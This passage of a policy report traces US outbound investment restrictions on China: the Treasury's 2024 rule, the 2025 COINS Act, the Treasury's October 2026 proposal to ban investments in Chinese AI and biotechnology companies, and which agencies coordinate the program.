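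This is lower than the 318 transactions a year that the Treasury assumed in its 2024 cost estimate, or about 556 over the same 21 months, but the Treasury had deliberately raised that estimate to allow for deals missing from its data. The data alone would give about 106 a year, or 185 over 21 months, and some of those deals would now be banned rather than reported. The remaining difference could be because investors stayed away from China, used the exceptions, or in some cases failed to report. The Treasury says it has been watching for deals that were "potentially prohibited or not notified".

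One such deal may be Benchmark's investment in Manus, a start-up that makes an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks for its user). Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led a $75 million funding round in the spring of 2025. Foreign Investment Watch, a trade publication, wrote that the Treasury had "reportedly contacted" the firm about it. The publication placed Manus's headquarters in Beijing and named Tencent and HSG, formerly Sequoia's China arm, as earlier investors. A consultant told the publication that he understood from others that such inquiries were happening but had no first-hand knowledge of them. *Treasury's Latest Moves* (2025), a June note from the law firm Proskauer, treated the review as fact but relied on a press report. These sources do not confirm the inquiry, and an inquiry would not mean that Benchmark broke the rule.

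The legal answer would depend on how Manus built its product. Under the rule, a company counts as developing another developer's model if it substantively modifies the model, but not if it merely runs its own software on it. If the company does modify the model, the compute used in the original training would then appear to count towards the thresholds, so a small start-up could exceed 10²³ operations without training a large model itself.

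## How Congress codified the program and what the Treasury proposed in 2026

The Treasury's 2024 rule depended on Biden's order and the emergency he had declared, so a later president could have ended the program without Congress. Members of Congress from both parties wanted a law instead. Congress did not pass one until December 2025, largely because lawmakers who agreed that US investment could help the Chinese military disagreed about how to prevent that.

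### The bills and their methods

The Congressional Research Service sorts the proposals by method: reviewing deals one by one, requiring investors to report them, banning them in key sectors, or sanctioning particular companies.

The 2023 version of the National Critical Capabilities Defense Act would have created a committee to review individual investments, with the power to regulate or prohibit them. Some called this a "reverse CFIUS", after the body that reviews foreign purchases of US businesses. The proposed committee resembles the review board that Biden's officials reportedly considered in 2022.

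Senators Bob Casey, a Democrat, and John Cornyn, a Republican, asked for much less in their Outbound Investment Transparency Act, which would have required US companies to notify the Treasury of certain investments. *Cornyn, Casey Outbound Investment Amendment Passes Senate* (2023), from Cornyn's office, lists the countries covered as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In July 2023, about two weeks before Biden signed his order, the Senate voted 91 to 6 to add the measure to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly bill that sets defense policy. CSIS's *Insight into the Senate's Outbound Investment Mechanism* describes the measure as scaled back from earlier proposals, which probably helps explain the large majority.

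| Measure | Method | Scope | Who would run it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Critical Capabilities Defense Act of 2023 | Case-by-case review, with power to prohibit | "National critical capabilities" in countries of concern | A new committee | Did not become law |
| Outbound Investment Transparency Act | Notification | Sensitive technologies in four countries | Treasury | Passed the Senate in July 2023 but did not survive in the final defense bill |
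| COINS Act of 2024 | Bans and notification | "Covered national security transactions" | Treasury | Fell out of the December 2024 spending bill |
| COINS Act of 2025 | Bans and notification, with optional sanctions on companies | Five technology sectors in six countries | Treasury | Signed on 18 December 2025 |

### McHenry's case for sanctions

In the Senate, 91 members voted for the amendment, but it was left out of the final bill. According to Roll Call, this was partly because Patrick McHenry, the Republican who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, opposed it. He favoured sanctions on companies that advance China's military over investment screening.

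McHenry had set out much of his reasoning in an October 2022 letter to Jake Sullivan, the National Security Adviser, when he was the senior Republican on the House Financial Services Committee (2022). He argued that equity investment was the wrong target. China held $3 trillion in reserves and earned nearly $10 billion a day from exports, and Chinese companies often depended far more on credit and sales than on foreign shareholders. A serious attempt to stop funding a company would have to cut off those sources too. He answered the argument about know-how similarly, saying that a Chinese company that American investors could no longer advise could buy the advice from Americans or their allies.

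McHenry was especially critical of case-by-case review. In 2021 CFIUS approved virtually every deal it reviewed and processed 90 percent of notices without imposing conditions, yet one case could take more than four months. He thought this approach suited a country that generally welcomes foreign investment but was "the last method one would choose" against bad actors in China, where the US government could hardly enforce conditions on a company. He also distrusted sector-based rules, because officials can stretch a sector's boundaries and some technologies don't belong to a single sector. He warned that future administrations would extend any such order beyond its original intent.

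Sponsors of the Senate measure replied that the government needed better information. Cornyn said notifications would make the investments more visible and help officials judge the security risks. McHenry had complained in 2022 that the administration was designing a policy before it had mapped the problem. That complaint is fair against a ban but much weaker against a bill meant mainly to gather the missing data. The Washington Examiner's *Republican Patrick McHenry puts China before US military lives*, an opinion article, quotes McHenry's broader claim that the legislation would "strengthen rather than weaken" Xi Jinping's objectives.

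Another weakness of sanctioning named companies is that officials must first identify them, whereas venture capitalists look for start-ups that few people have heard of. A rule based on technology can cover a company from its first day, although the investor must work out whether the rule applies. McHenry had the better case on large, established military suppliers, which the government can name and which can easily replace American shareholders. His approach would do little about a new AI company whose founders want an American investor's contacts.

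McHenry's letter also bears on who ran the policy under Biden. He addressed it to Sullivan, mentioned Peter Harrell as Sullivan's colleague, and sent copies to Janet Yellen and the committee's chairwoman. He didn't copy Brian Deese, the NEC director. McHenry, a well-placed member of Congress, therefore treated the order as the NSC's project, with the Treasury as the other interested party. But he was an outsider who cited press reports about the plans, so his choice of recipients is weak evidence about internal meetings.

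### How the 2025 bill succeeded

By December 2024 lawmakers had a more ambitious text, the *Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2024*, which would have put the Treasury in charge and authorised $150 million for the work. Congressional leaders dropped it from that month's spending bill. They do not seem to have rejected its wording, because much of it came back a year later. The 2025 law has almost the same ban clause as S. 5598, a Senate bill from the same Congress as the 2024 act, but adds foreign entities that a US person controls.

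McHenry had left by the time Congress took up the subject again, according to The Star's *US Congress unveils bill with curbs on China tech investment* (2025). Cornyn and Andy Barr, a House Republican, led the new version, the FIGHT China Act. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that in late November 2025 nearly two dozen policy experts urged congressional leaders to include it in the defense bill, arguing that US investment strengthened a system that sought to displace American leadership. The Office of Congressman Andy Barr (2025) said the bill would make Trump's "America First Investment Policy permanent".

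In the House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Victories Pass the House in the NDAA* (2025), the committee's chairman thanked the Speaker, the majority leader and five other members of Congress for getting the restrictions passed. McHenry's departure and the support of Republican leaders are the most likely reasons this version passed. The White House may have helped behind the scenes, but these statements credit Congress and do not mention the NEC.

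### What the COINS Act changes

Trump signed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, on 18 December 2025 as part of the defense bill. It places the program in the Defense Production Act of 1950, so the program no longer depends on a declared emergency. The COINS Act ends after seven years, in December 2032, so Barr's word "permanent" was too strong. PolicyRisk's *§4581 Prohibition on Investments* (2026) reproduces the clause that sets this limit.

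The act makes reporting, the core of the Casey-Cornyn bill, compulsory but leaves bans to the Treasury's discretion. In the statutory text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 8521* (2025), the Treasury Secretary "may" prohibit transactions but "shall", within 450 days (by 13 March 2027), issue regulations requiring notification. If the Secretary chooses not to ban a deal in a "prohibited technology", the investor must still report it.

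The COINS Act expands the list of countries from one to six, adding Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela "under the regime of Nicolas Maduro Moros" to China. The law firm Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* predicts that this will matter little to most investors because US sanctions already restrict business with the five additions. The act also adds high-performance computing and hypersonic systems (weapons and vehicles that travel at more than five times the speed of sound) to the three sectors in Biden's order. The Treasury may add other sectors after consulting congressional committees and taking public comment.

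The act's broader definition of covered companies could matter more. The 2024 rule can cover a company based outside China if Chinese persons own half or more of it. The act also covers a company that is "subject to the direction or control" of a country of concern or of certain persons tied to it, whoever owns the shares. The Treasury must decide what counts as control.

In return, investors will be able to ask the Treasury for confidential, non-binding feedback on a deal, and the Treasury may publish a database of covered companies. Steptoe notes that industry asked for both while the Treasury was drafting the 2024 rule and that the Treasury refused.

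The act also includes McHenry's preferred method as an option. The President may bar Americans from investing in, or buying significant amounts of, the shares or debt of a Chinese company that knowingly does significant business in the defense or surveillance sectors. Barr's office called the legislation the strongest sanctions Congress had ever passed on China, but this part of the act does not require a president to sanction anyone.

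When it writes the regulations, the Treasury must consult the secretaries of Commerce and State and, "as appropriate", the heads of other relevant departments and agencies. For the yearly assessment of which technologies pose an acute threat, the act adds Defense, Energy and the Director of National Intelligence where applicable. Biden had asked only for a report to himself, but the act requires a first report to Congress by June 2027 and yearly testimony from the Treasury and Commerce secretaries or their designees.

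The act names neither the NEC nor the NSC. This omission is weaker evidence about the NEC than the NEC's absence from Biden's order. Biden was arranging his own staff and could have given the NEC a task, while Congress usually leaves presidents to decide how their advisers work together. Because the act omits both councils, it also can't show which of them matters more.

### The rule the Treasury proposed in October 2026

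On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed regulations to carry out the act. They would ban covered investments in companies that develop any AI system and are tied to China or another country of concern. The draft uses the term "super intelligence systems", or "SI systems", because Trump had renamed AI in an executive order on 29 September (Stan, 2026, *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*).

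The proposal would remove the 2024 rule's tests of what a model is for and how much computing power went into training it. Judged only by DeepSeek-V3's training compute, a covered investment in DeepSeek currently requires only a notification, but the proposal would make it illegal. According to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), the new definition covers anything that runs on a model, including agent software, industrial robots, self-driving cars and drones.

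The second large change is the addition of biotechnology, which Congress had not listed. According to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026), the proposed bans cover companies that use biological systems to make medicines, vaccines or biofuels, companies that work on toxins and explosives, and brain-computer interfaces. The bans are broad and mostly have no technical limits. Rhodium Group had expected the Treasury to begin by requiring notifications, to learn about the risks, and to ban at most a few niches with clear military uses.

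Several smaller changes would close gaps in the current program:

- An otherwise notifiable deal would become illegal if the company is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list, or on a forthcoming list of biotechnology companies.
- US executives at foreign companies would have to report notifiable deals that they knowingly direct. At present they only have to stay out of directing prohibited ones.
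- A company's "principal place of business" would include the place where it mainly operates, even if its formal headquarters are elsewhere.

Rhodium Group connects the last of these to Manus, the AI start-up that Benchmark backed in 2025. Rhodium says the Treasury struggled to justify reviewing that investment because Manus had moved its legal home to Singapore.

The proposal is stricter only in some respects. It would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases, according to the Associated Press article *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (ABC News, 2026). Trump had said in February 2025 that his administration would consider restricting publicly traded securities, but Congress then exempted them in the COINS Act.

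### Reasons and objections

*Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026), a reprint of the department's press release, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the rules would "prevent our adversaries from using U.S. investment to develop critical technologies" and give investors clarity. These goals would justify almost any version of the program, including the old one. Rhodium Group explains the change on AI more specifically, saying that models are improving too fast for a single benchmark to pick out the advanced ones.

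A flat ban solves that problem, and investors would not have to guess a developer's intentions. But it would apply to a Chinese company that builds farm robots or an accounting agent as well as one that builds targeting software. Some US business groups had supported the existing program because it was narrowly tailored, according to the Congressional Research Service. The proposal would remove much of that tailoring. The Treasury would also lose the information it gets from reports on AI investments that are currently legal, because those investments would stop.

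Opponents can draw two legal arguments from the COINS Act, though neither looks decisive. Congress wrote that the Treasury "should" choose the least burdensome alternative that achieves its objectives, but "should" is weaker than "must". Congress also listed AI systems under both prohibited and notifiable technologies, which suggests that it expected some AI deals to remain legal, but the act lets the Treasury set the technical limits of each category.

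Competition from other countries is the more practical worry. Rhodium Group reports that the Treasury itself worries that American drug companies could lose access to Chinese research while European rivals keep theirs. The firm expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt similar controls. Jason Chipman, a WilmerHale partner, told the Associated Press that investors would need more substantial compliance programs. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, welcomed the proposal, saying capital can speed up military technology "just as surely as technology transfer can".

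The public may comment until 7 December 2026. The Treasury must then issue a final rule by March 2027, and that rule will set its own effective date. Until then, the 2024 rule still applies, including its tests based on use and training compute. Even after the new rule takes effect, the Treasury would keep applying the 2024 rule to deals made while it was in force. The Treasury is already enforcing the 2024 rule, and in July 2026 it fined a US company $200,000 for not reporting a subsidiary's $92,500 investment in a Chinese AI and robotics company.

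### Who coordinates the program under Trump

Trump gave his first instructions on the program on the day he took office, in a memorandum titled *America First Trade Policy* (White House, 2025). Its nine addressees included the Assistant to the President for Economic Policy, Kevin Hassett, who was also the NEC director (Rosenthal, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025, *President Trump Issues Sweeping Trade Policy Review Directives to Key Agencies*). Trump told Hassett to review the exemptions from steel and aluminium tariffs, but gave the review of Biden's investment order to the Treasury Secretary, in consultation with Commerce.

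A month later, the White House's *Memorandum on America First Investment Policy* (2025) went to sixteen officials, including the National Security Adviser and the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers but not the NEC director. Trump again put the Treasury in charge of new rules, this time in consultation with State, Defense, Commerce and the US Trade Representative. He also wanted the White House science office to help keep the list of sectors up to date.

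Neither memorandum's address list is good evidence on its own. The January memorandum went to the NEC director but not the National Security Adviser, and the February one went to the Adviser but not the director. The assignments in the memoranda are better evidence. In January Trump put the NEC director in charge of an economic review, but in the same section he assigned outbound investment to someone else.

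The NSC has lost much of its capacity to coordinate. Just Security's *The Missing Convener*, published before the October proposal, describes how the administration sidelined about 160 officials on loan from other agencies, later dismissed many career staff and removed the National Security Adviser, whose post the Secretary of State then also held. The article warns that departments will write investment rules in isolation, each with its own idea of national security risk, and cites the COINS Act regulations as an example. It argues that the White House budget office reviews regulations too late in the process to replace the NSC.

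The October proposal offers some support for this warning. The Treasury wants to abandon compute thresholds for AI investment, and Rhodium Group can't yet tell whether Commerce will do the same in its export controls. But the COINS Act requires the Treasury to consult Commerce and State regardless of the NSC's condition, and two departments can have good reasons to differ.

Rhodium Group credits the proposal to Bessent and says he has played a critical role in shaping AI policy. This is an outside firm's judgement, but it is consistent with Trump and Congress both giving the Treasury Secretary responsibility for the program. Neither memorandum nor the COINS Act gives the NEC the task of coordination, and neither Rhodium Group nor Just Security describes it as having taken on that role, though in principle it could have done so with a weaker NSC.
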